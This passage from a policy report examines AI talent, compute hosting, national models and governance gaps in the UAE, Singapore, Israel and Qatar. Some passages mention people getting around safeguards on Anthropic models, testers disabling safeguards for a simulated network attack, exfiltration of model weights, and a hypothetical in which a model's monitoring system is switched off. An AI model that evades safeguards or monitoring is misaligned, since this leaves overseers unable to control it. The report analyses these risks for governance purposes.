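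None of the migration data for the Gulf extends past 2025, so the effect of the war with Iran on expatriates is unknown, and BCG also says it is too early to tell. More people may leave than in Israel, because foreigners in Dubai usually have another country to return to, few can become citizens, and many never planned to stay. The UAE has about 63,000 AI specialists by LinkedIn's count, and if an extra tenth of them left, the loss would exceed a year's net arrivals. But an engineer who would earn a fifth as much in Bengaluru has a strong reason to stay through a short war.

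Singapore's main risk is political. About 1.9 million of its 6.1 million residents are neither citizens nor permanent residents. In 2011, after years of rapid immigration, the ruling party won only 60 percent of the vote, its worst result since independence, and the government then tightened the rules for foreign workers. More recently, opposition politicians have attacked a trade agreement with India, which they say lets in too many Indian professionals. The government denies this, but in 2023 it introduced COMPASS, which gives points for local hiring and a mix of nationalities. AI specialists have kept their bonus points so far, but these would be harder to defend if AI began to replace local office workers.

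### Engineers or leading researchers?

Zeki's data also track moves by AI authors and inventors, and the numbers are tiny. Stanford HAI reports them as monthly averages over a year. The UAE's average of 2.58 works out at a net gain of 31 people in 2025:

| Country | Net gain of authors and inventors, 2025 | Net gain of AI specialists on LinkedIn, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | about +29,000 |
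| United Arab Emirates | +31 | about +4,000 |
| Singapore | −31 | about +700 |
| Israel | −23 | about −300 |

The UAE gained more than a hundred times as many AI specialists as authors and inventors. Most of the newcomers are probably engineers, data analysts and managers who apply existing systems rather than do frontier research. Singapore gained specialists but lost 31 of its 6,600 authors, a change too small to mean much.

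Zeki may miss recent arrivals because it identifies people by what they publish or build, which takes time to appear. The American gain fell by 80 percent in one year, perhaps partly because of this delay. Even so, the UAE's gain would have to be many times larger to come near the LinkedIn figure.

Small numbers can still matter in research. A 100-person MBZUAI class is three times the UAE's net gain of authors and inventors. The university also cites its place among the top institutions for AI on CSRankings, a website that counts professors' papers at leading conferences. Those conferences have demanding reviewers, so the ranking is better evidence of quality than a LinkedIn profile. But it credits all of a professor's past papers to their current employer. If MBZUAI hires someone who wrote 40 such papers elsewhere, it gains all 40. The ranking shows that Abu Dhabi has hired accomplished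 people, but not how much they have achieved since they arrived.

Singapore has more AI authors and inventors per head than the United States, but it received only 1.3 AI patents per 100,000 residents in 2024, compared with 4.7 in the United States. Patents are an imperfect measure of talent because companies often register them where their headquarters or lawyers are. This may be why Luxembourg received 12.3 per 100,000.

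Of the four states, Israel has the strongest evidence of a deep pool of AI talent. Pal and colleagues, who leave out China, rank it seventh in the world for its total number of AI researchers and engineers, which is high for a country of 10 million. AI companies have also invested in its researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv when he started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

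## Do hosted chips and hired researchers give a state AI capability of its own?

A state has AI capability of its own if it can build or adapt models, run them for its own purposes and keep doing so even if a foreign supplier objects. Stargate UAE is a good test of how much hosting contributes to that capability, because different companies build, run and supply the site.

### Who controls Stargate UAE?

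G42's subsidiary Khazna built the first two buildings. The partners haven't disclosed who owns the chips, though Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, and Verdict reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The table compares the cluster with Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for which CNAS lists the partners.

| | Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi government cloud |
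|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Khazna | G42 and its cloud unit Core42 |
| Owner of the chips | probably G42 | probably the government, the project's listed owner |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Oracle |
| Main user | OpenAI | government agencies and regulated industries |
| Law that applies to the operator | Emirati and American | Emirati and American |
| Who can stop new chips or updates | US government, Nvidia, Oracle | US government, Nvidia, Oracle |

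The government cloud and the campus differ most in who uses the chips. Abu Dhabi's agencies run their own work on the government cloud, while the U.S. Department of Commerce said in 2025 that the campus's compute was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the gigawatt of capacity, once finished, could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. But they would use those models as customers, and OpenAI would still decide which models to offer and on what terms.

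G42 also wants chips that it controls. In October 2025, after the US government had left it out of the first approvals, it told Semafor that it could safely own advanced chips as well as house them. Under the original deal for up to 500,000 chips a year, G42 would keep 20 percent, or up to 100,000 a year, and American companies would get the rest, according to SemiAnalysis.

G42 has promised Washington a system for monitoring even the chips G42 itself owns. According to G42's announcement, the system is meant to verify where the chips are, log who uses them and track the work on them cryptographically. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the company is already piloting the system, which is meant to work in real time. Neither source describes a matching right for Emirati officials to see what OpenAI computes. If the system works as planned, Washington could know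 more about Emirati-owned chips than Abu Dhabi knows about some of the chips in the UAE.

The government cloud gives Abu Dhabi more control, but Oracle still runs it. Because Oracle is American, the CLOUD Act still applies to data stored inside the emirate. If the government alone holds the encryption keys, Oracle could hand over only unreadable files. Encryption wouldn't help if Oracle had to stop the service.

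### How common are American operators?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure this outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about sovereign computing projects for each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

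American companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number but 48 percent by value. For AI projects, their shares were 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Across all projects, companies from the host country operated only 11 percent by value. Another 36 percent had no known operator, so the American share of projects with a known operator was about 75 percent by value.

International law gives governments two main grounds for regulating a data center. The host government has authority because the site is on its territory, and the operator's government has authority because the company is its national. Washington could therefore order Oracle to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi or keep records of what the customer runs. Richardson and colleagues stress that this legal claim isn't the same as control. If the UAE forbade Oracle to comply, Oracle would have to break one country's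 law, and the outcome would depend on which government could do the company more harm.

They estimate how much of the world's computing capacity Washington could reach in this way. About 54 percent is in the United States, and American companies operate 48 percent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

For AI, the estimated share of compute within Washington's reach rises to 80 percent. The calculation uses money as a measure of compute and counts planned sites along with existing ones, but a check with different data gives a similar result. If 75 percent of AI compute is in the United States, 15 percent is in China with no American operators, and American companies run 56 percent of the remaining 10 percent, then 81 percent is within Washington's reach. The data are too old to include Stargate UAE, which would raise the figure slightly.

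Government-backed projects follow a similar pattern. More than three-fifths of the sovereign AI projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, which could reflect more independence or just less disclosure. CNAS concludes that national data centers mostly shift a country's dependence from American clouds to American chips and servers.

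### What models have these states made?

A hired research team can build a model without any chips at home. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, its largest model, on up to 4,096 A100 chips that it rented from Amazon. The institute started from scratch and used 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The same year, G42, the university MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras released Jais, an Arabic and English model they had trained on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. Singapore's national AI program also rented Amazon's chips for the first version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages.

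The table lists some of the main models and how each compared with others when it came out. Where a developer has published the number of tokens, the compute figure comes from the same formula.

| Model | Starting point | Training operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE, 2023 | scratch | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | about 70% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge; GPT-4 had 86% |
| Jais 13B, UAE, 2023 | scratch | 3 × 10²² | among the best open models in Arabic |
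| Falcon-H1 34B, UAE, 2025 | scratch | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | similar to open models twice its size, by its developer's tests |
| K2 Think, UAE, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | not published | 81% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest; GPT-5 had 95% |
| K2-V2, UAE, 2025 | scratch | 5 × 10²⁴ | above Qwen2.5-72B, by its developer's tests |
| SEA-LION v4, Singapore, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B; another version uses Google's Gemma 3 | 2 × 10²² added to Qwen | strong for its size on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages |
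| Jamba 1.5 Large, Israel, 2024 | scratch | not published | 65% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests; GPT-4o had 79% |

The UAE's largest models have fallen further behind the frontier in compute. Falcon 180B used about a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out six months earlier. Two years later, K2-V2 used slightly more than Falcon, but only about a hundredth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from the same year. No model from these states seems to have caught up since. American and Chinese companies made all 50 of the top-ranked models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

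Benchmark scores for MBZUAI's K2 models (unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot) also need careful interpretation. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests used to evaluate K2 Think were in its training data. The AIME result may be sounder, but K2 Think generates several answers and picks the best, while GPT-5's score is based on single answers. MBZUAI had also built K2 Think on a Chinese model, even though the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China. The university ended that dependence with K2-V2, which it trained from scratch, and it published the model's data and methods.

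SEA-LION takes the cheapest route, which is to train an existing model further. Its Qwen version added about 100 billion tokens of training to the 36 trillion that Alibaba had used, an increase of about 0.3 percent. That can be enough to improve a model's performance in a language that the original developer neglected. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions that SEA-LION's supporters credit it with beating leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. But local training doesn't guarantee a lead. On ArabicMMLU, a 2024 test based on school exams, the best Jais model scored 62 percent and GPT-4 scored 73 percent.

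Israel once had a developer near the frontier. AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in 2021 with 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. AI21's later Jamba models are designed to handle long documents efficiently. Elsewhere in Israel, Lightricks trains its own video models, and the nonprofit Dicta adapts foreign open models to Hebrew. None of these developers competes with OpenAI or Anthropic on general ability.

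More chips at home could help the UAE catch up. If all 35,000 GB300s in G42's 2025 allowance arrived and ran at 40 percent efficiency, they could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about 30 hours and complete a run as large as Grok 4's in five and a half months. The larger run would match a mid-2025 frontier model in compute but not necessarily in quality, because leading developers also have years of unpublished experience with data and training methods. Hired researchers can bring some of that experience, but they can also leave and take it with them. Several people who helped build the first Falcon models left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris and New York.

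### When suppliers cut off access

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including customers who used them through large cloud platforms. It restored international access to the more widely used model on July 1.

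The cutoff lasted less than three weeks. Hosting the models locally would not have protected anyone from it, because the order covered foreign persons everywhere. An Emirati ministry would have lost access even if the models had been running on chips in Abu Dhabi.

A supplier can also cut off a government on its own initiative, as happened to Israel's military. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its prewar level by March 2024. The military also has its own systems. Intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that one of them, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 people. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database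 for cross-checking intelligence. Israel can apply AI on a large scale without a frontier developer, though not necessarily accurately.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out and planned to take it to Amazon. Microsoft's other work for the military continued.

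The unit lost a supplier but probably little capability, since it could store its files with another cloud company. Israel had prepared for such disputes in its $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon, which reportedly bars them from suspending service over how the government uses it. Such a contract can protect a customer if the company changes its mind, but it would be much less useful if the company's own government ordered it to cut off service.

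Microsoft has also imposed limits on G42. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that G42 may not use Microsoft's AI chips for surveillance and needs approval before sharing the technology with foreign governments or militaries.

### Does a state need a frontier developer?

The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, argues that most countries don't need one. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe its view, a country needs some domestic compute for essential services and will fall behind mainly if it fails to use the AI already available. Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a developer can match an old model with an eighth of the compute, even without faster chips. A tax office that wants to answer letters or find errors may never need the best model.

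The opposing view is that users without a frontier developer at home need a foreign government's permission to use frontier AI, as events in June 2026 showed. This dependence matters most when they face an opponent, because a country whose attackers have better AI than its defenders could lose control of its power grid. By comparison, a company that loses its chatbot for three weeks only loses some productivity.

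How much a state loses by using a weaker substitute depends on the task. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same help from them. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to a defender who wants to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

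Woodward and Rogoyski reject full independence as a goal for countries that start with little. They expect a single large frontier training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The UAE could pay that, but it would still need American chips, and they find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They recommend more modest forms of independence:

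| What the state controls | How | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | domestic computers with open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | authority over data and the right to audit AI systems | modest, mainly legal work |
| National models | adapt open-weight models to local languages and needs | under $10 million per model |
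| Testing and skills | staff who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | tens of millions of dollars a year |

The first of these is well within reach for all four small states. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 H100s. Three eight-chip servers would hold the model and leave enough memory to handle some users' requests. At $300,000 a server, the hardware for one copy would cost under $1 million, and $100 million would buy about 110 copies. Those copies wouldn't serve a whole population, but they could keep the most important government work going through a cutoff.

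Open-weight models have political risks too. Reports in July 2026 said the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and Beijing could also decide not to release its next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawfully downloaded copies and the computers to run them. This advice is harder for the UAE to follow than for Singapore, because the UAE's access to American chips depends partly on limiting its ties with China.

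For most public services, a state seems better off using available models than developing its own. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a weakness in cyber defense and intelligence, but a national frontier developer would only partly fix it. An Emirati company with the world's best model would still need new chips from Nvidia to stay ahead.

### Can the host bargain?

A foreign company can demand good terms before it builds a mine or an oil field. Afterward it can't take the site away, so the host government can raise taxes or seize it. Economists call this common pattern the obsolescing bargain. Yew and colleagues compare AI with the Middle Eastern oil concessions of the 20th century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land. The oil states later nationalized much of the industry and kept the profits.

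Sam Winter-Levy, a coauthor of the Carnegie data center model, thinks the Gulf states have some of this leverage. He told Arab News they could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. OpenAI would notice the loss of a full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, because even a fast replacement would take more than a year to build.

But compute is a much weaker resource for a host than oil. The oil was already in the ground, whereas most of a data center's value comes from chips the host has to import. A seized site would get no new chips and would soon fall behind. OpenAI could also eventually replace the site. At Epoch's price, the planned gigawatt would be less than 3 percent of the $1.4 trillion in data center commitments that Altman mentioned in 2025.

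A break with the United States would also put at risk the UAE's American investments and the military partnership it relied on during the war with Iran. Its ambassador in Washington has said of American technology, "We are not hedging", according to the UAE Embassy. That probably helped win the trust of officials who decide on chip exports, but it makes any threat to buy elsewhere less believable. The Iranian attacks weaken the UAE's position further, because it now has to persuade foreign tenants that the site is safe.

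Smaller demands are more realistic. Abu Dhabi could ask for a guaranteed share of the compute for local users, advance notice before a model is withdrawn, or the right to keep running a model during a dispute. It has the most to offer when OpenAI wants several things from it, as in late 2026, when the company was seeking both investment and new business there. The UAE can also withhold approval for the next phase of the campus, which is a more credible threat than closing a working site.

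Israel's bargaining power comes from the networking engineers Nvidia acquired with Mellanox. Nvidia needs them and would struggle to replace thousands of them quickly, which gives it a reason to keep investing in Israel and to lobby for good relations. But the Israeli government can't order the engineers to stop working for Nvidia as easily as the UAE could cut power to a data center. The engineers have more leverage than the state, since they can ask for higher pay or move abroad.

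## What do these states change for the governance of AI?

Governments can regulate frontier AI through its hardware, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than code. To do this, a regulator must know where the large clusters are and have authority over the companies that operate them. Regulators can locate the clusters fairly well from satellite images. Their authority depends on which country's law a company has to obey, which is harder to determine when the cluster is in Abu Dhabi.

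The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus are large enough to matter. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. If the buildings hold the 253,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects and run at 40 percent efficiency, they can perform:

253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁰ operations a second

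A training run there would pass the EU's threshold in 28 hours and California's in eleven and a half days.

### What changes when the cluster is abroad

An American inspector can visit a site in Texas with a warrant, but needs the Emirati government's consent to enter one in Abu Dhabi. Washington has obtained some access through its chip deals, though mainly to check that nobody diverts the hardware. The war could slow inspections. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes smaller, hardened sites, and if the UAE replaces its campus with them, inspectors will have to visit more buildings, some perhaps underground.

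Model files are the most valuable thing to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single drive and passes through a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Operators can encrypt the file and cap the data that leaves the building. A cap works well for a site that only trains models, since it has little reason to send out a terabyte, but less well for one that serves a popular chatbot, because 250 million ordinary answers add up to about that much data.

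RAND, an American research organization, concluded in 2024 that developers couldn't yet protect their models from the most capable states and would need help from government security agencies. In Abu Dhabi, those agencies answer to Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42, the company that built the site. An American developer would have to trust him both to host its best models and to protect them, or keep them in the United States.

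All four small states signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, along with the United States and five other countries. *Ahead of QUAD* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that it commits them to a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to protecting them together. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as combating unauthorized transfer and misuse. The declaration should help against theft by outsiders, but it doesn't address a host government that wants a copy of the technology for itself.

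Two governments can also give an operator opposite orders, for example when the United States demands files under the CLOUD Act and the UAE forbids their release. Even close American allies worry about such demands. According to Chatham House, a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that they put Canada's data sovereignty at risk.

One remedy is a "data embassy", a data center where the host country agrees to let another country's law apply. Estonia has kept backups of its government data in one in Luxembourg since 2017, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow similar arrangements for foreign governments and companies. A data embassy settles which law governs the data, but the host country still controls the electricity supply and physical access to the site.

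### An American model in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a large developer based in California trains a model in the two finished buildings. The training uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations and takes about five weeks. The developer then uses the model internally for three months before selling access in Europe. The table lists the main obligations at each stage.

| Stage | United States | European Union | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
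| Chips arrive | export rules | none | ordinary import and building rules |
| Training | California: publish a safety framework | notify the Commission within two weeks, if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU | no clear safety duty |
| Internal use | California: send the state regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | none clearly applies | no clear safety duty |
| Sale | California: publish a transparency report | documentation, copyright policy, risk assessment, security | general laws on data and cybercrime |
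| Theft of the model | California: report it if it leads to death or injury | report it within five days, under a voluntary code | no known duty to tell foreign regulators |
| Entry to the building | only with Emirati consent | none | full power |

The American column lists mostly Californian law because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) confirms for August 2026. California's duties depend on the developer and the size of the model, so they still apply when a Californian company operates abroad. They may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 aims to limit state AI laws, according to Stanford HAI, although only Congress or the courts could override California's statute.

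The EU has authority over foreign AI developers because they want European customers. It can require a developer to appoint a representative in the EU, demand access to its model and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. These powers don't depend on where the chips are. But if the developer never offers the model in Europe, the EU has little power over it.

In this example, the EU's rules cover theft more fully than California's. If a spy copies the model and nobody gets hurt, California's law doesn't clearly require a report. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires one, but only from developers that have signed it.

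The largest gap is in the three months of internal use, when a company might use the model to write software or speed up its own AI research. A model that behaves dangerously could do harm during that time, long before any customer sees it. Only California clearly requires the developer to report on that risk, and it has no inspectors in Abu Dhabi. American export officials might be able to enter the building, but they enforce rules about chips. Emirati officials could enter at any time, but no published Emirati law appears to specify what they should check.

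If G42 trained the same model on its own chips for Emirati customers, even California's duties would no longer apply. Once installed, the 35,000 GB300 chips in its allowance would pass California's training-compute threshold in 33 days.

### Should democracies host the compute?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal who the hosts are. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a company more easily once the company has sunk billions into its territory. The countries where developers are based have the first claim to set the rules, but the paper's authors expect hosts to have "a substantial say" over which safety tests developers must run, which values models embody and which uses are allowed. They compare a bloc of hosts with OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that even a single-digit percentage of world compute could give the bloc leverage if it could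 credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

They fear that autocratic hosts would use this influence badly. In their view, Gulf governments want AI for surveillance and social control and have uncomfortably close ties to China. They also think authoritarian states handle dangerous technology worse, because officials hide failures and punish people who report bad news, as at Chernobyl. They want the United States and other democracies to form a loose coalition that builds data centers faster, gives members better access to chips, recognizes each other's safety tests and shares standards for reporting incidents. They still want Washington to work with the Gulf, but without relying on it too heavily.

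The argument about influence looks weak for now. The planned gigawatt would be at most about 1 percent of world compute, whereas OPEC pumps roughly a third of the world's oil. The UAE would need most of its 5-gigawatt campus, or partners such as Saudi Arabia, to reach the share Phillips-Robins and his coauthors have in mind. They also concede that a country doesn't automatically control the models it hosts.

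Ireland's regulators have real power over companies such as Meta because EU privacy law puts them in charge of companies with their European headquarters in Dublin. Ireland has also hosted American data centers for years, but those alone would have given it much less power. The UAE has data centers too, but it lacks a large market and a body of AI law.

Chernobyl is also an imperfect comparison for Stargate UAE, because American engineers would run the models in Abu Dhabi under American management. The comparison fits an Emirati state laboratory better, though it would also fit Stargate UAE if local staff were afraid to report what they saw.

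Supporters of the chip deals say American licenses keep control in Washington, which is largely true of the supply of chips. But the license conditions mostly concern China and diversion, and Emirati government agencies no longer need licenses at all. Washington could attach conditions on safety testing or surveillance to future approvals, though the published terms contain little on either.

Their other reply is that a refusal would send the Gulf to Chinese suppliers. Huawei's cloud business already supports government computing in Saudi Arabia, Chatham House notes, so this is more than a hypothetical threat. For frontier training it is still unconvincing, because Huawei makes too few good chips. For surveillance it is much more convincing, because surveillance needs so few. Suppose a government wants to transcribe ten minutes of phone calls a day for each of 10 million people, and one H100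 can transcribe speech 200 times faster than people talk:

10,000,000 × 10 minutes ÷ (200 × 1,440 minutes) ≈ 350 chips

Refusing to sell American chips could keep an autocracy from training a frontier model, but would do little to stop it from eavesdropping on its residents, because Huawei could easily supply equivalent chips for that purpose.

### Surveillance, courts and whistleblowers

OpenAI promotes its international program as a way to build on "democratic AI rails", but Chatham House points out that the program's first partner government, the UAE, is a federation of monarchies. The UAE bans political parties and has a record of surveilling its critics. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to hack the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Police arrested him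 the next year, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

Spyware of that kind gives an agency more recordings and messages than its staff can review. Language models can summarize every conversation and pick out the few that a human should hear, so an agency that once had to limit itself to a hundred targets could monitor a whole city.

Someone in the UAE who suspects this has few ways to challenge it. The US State Department has reported that political leaders can review Emirati court decisions. A company such as OpenAI has two options that aren't open to a resident whose calls the government has recorded. It could use the commercial courts in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, which apply English common law and employ foreign judges, or it could insist on arbitration abroad.

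Staff who want to report wrongdoing are in a similar position. Suppose a technician in Abu Dhabi discovers that someone has switched off the system that monitors a model. California's law protects the developer's employees who manage serious risks, but the technician works for Khazna, not the developer. Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that damages the state's reputation. A technician who loses the job may also lose the visa that comes with it. The free zones have some whistleblower rules, but these probably don't cover a data center outside the zones.

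OpenAI could fix part of this itself. It could give contractors at the site a confidential line to its safety staff in California and promise to relocate anyone who suffers for using it. It would be better if the UAE government agreed not to prosecute contractors who use the line. The governments that signed the Paris declaration of November 2026 promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, but the UAE did not sign.

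Hosting data centers in democracies doesn't by itself prevent their misuse. Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft servers in Europe, under some of the world's strictest privacy laws, and Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed them. It seems to have acted because employees and reporters could talk to each other, and because it was embarrassed to break its own rule. Both are less likely where the same government is the customer, owns the data center and runs the police.

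### Singapore writes the tests

Singapore has had more influence on AI governance than the UAE, although it has publicized far less compute. Its government released AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022. A company uses the toolkit to run technical tests on its own AI system, for example to check whether the system treats groups of people differently, and answers a checklist about how it manages the system. The software then produces a report. The toolkit is voluntary and has no pass mark.

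Singapore designated its AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, in 2024. The institute belongs to an international network whose other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The UAE, Qatar and Israel aren't members. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name.

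Members of the network test models together. Singapore led an exercise that compared safeguards across ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. This work is useful for a small country because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice.

Singapore has also tried to organize other governments and researchers. Singapore and Rwanda published the AI Playbook for Small States, which compiles strategies from members of the Forum of Small States, a group at the United Nations. Singapore also introduced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. RSIS describes small states as "honest brokers" in this field, though RSIS is Singaporean.

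These states have influenced some AI guidance in other countries. The 2024 guide to AI governance from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, draws heavily on Singapore's framework, including its principles and many of its recommendations. Both are voluntary. Vietnam became the first ASEAN member to pass a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, and it chose binding duties that rise with risk, which looks more like the EU's approach.

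Prabhakar and colleagues explain why voluntary guidance is hard to judge. It can describe good practice in more detail than a statute, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Its effect may also be indirect. If European regulators adopt a test that Singapore helped design, developers will have to take it seriously, but few people will trace the rule back to Singapore. There is no clear case yet of a binding law that resulted from a meeting Singapore convened.

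The UAE relies more on money and access. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and pledged $1 billion in 2025 for AI projects in Africa. In November 2026 it joined a French declaration on AI and children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). These efforts win partners and goodwill, but they have produced no widely used tests or standards comparable to Singapore's. Joining the testing network would be an easy first step, and the UAE could offer it a very large cluster to run tests on, which most members lack.

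### Would an agreement among large economies be enough?

None of the four small states belongs to the G20, the main forum of large economies. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The table shows who takes part in the G20 and some other current initiatives.

| | UAE | Qatar | Singapore | Israel | United States | China |
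|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Network of testing institutes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paris declaration | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| San Francisco Declaration | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | open | open | open | open | open | open |

An agreement that covered only the United States and China would leave out about 10 percent of the world's compute. But share of compute is the wrong measure, because one cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. Abu Dhabi's two buildings would hold about half a percent of the world's compute, but in two months they could do as much computation as Epoch estimates was used to train Grok 4.

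Most of this gap would close if the agreement applied to companies as well as territory. American rules for OpenAI could cover its work in Abu Dhabi, as California's already do. The agreement would still miss the chips that G42 owns and operates itself, and G42's share of the original chip deal could add about as much computing power every year as the first two buildings will hold. The United States could cover those chips by making its rules a condition of sale. It can therefore extend an agreement to most host countries without inviting them to join, though it would still need their consent for inspections and their cooperation to learn about accidents.

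The Paris declaration of November 9, 2026, by contrast, is open to anyone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, lists nine. Bahrain is on both lists and is the only Gulf state on either. The later text also adds "verification" to the urgent goals.

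Some of the declaration's promises apply to companies wherever they operate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the developers that agreed to build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. On paper, that applies to an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi even though the UAE hasn't signed, and it covers the three months in the hypothetical when legal coverage is weakest. But the declaration is voluntary, and Google, Meta and xAI are not on the lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

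The United Nations includes every host state, but its new AI bodies can't bind any of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel writes reports, and neither body's mandate covers military uses. The Security Council, which met on AI in September 2026, can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason to expect the two to agree soon.

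If they did agree, China would want some assurance that American companies weren't training forbidden models in the Gulf. The UAE would then have to decide whether to admit inspectors Beijing trusts to a site near an air base that hosts American troops. It could demand a lot in return, probably more than it can get today by threatening to switch off the power. Singapore, which hosts both American and Chinese technology companies, would be a more natural place to work out the terms. But it has signed the San Francisco Declaration too, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

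## How should forecasts of the spread of AI capability account for small states?

Governments that want to set rules for host states need to know roughly which states will be hosts. A forecast that thirty countries will "have advanced AI" by 2030 doesn't help them much, because "advanced AI" could mean any of at least four capabilities, which will probably reach very different numbers of states. The ranges in the table are judgments, not model outputs.

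| Capability | What it takes | States in late 2026 | Plausible range around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting AI sites of several hundred megawatts | permission for chips, power, someone to pay | a few | 10–25 |
| Training frontier models | billions of dollars, tens of thousands of chips, experienced researchers | 2 | 2–4 |
| Running strong open-weight models | about $1 million of servers, a few engineers | most could | more than 150 could |
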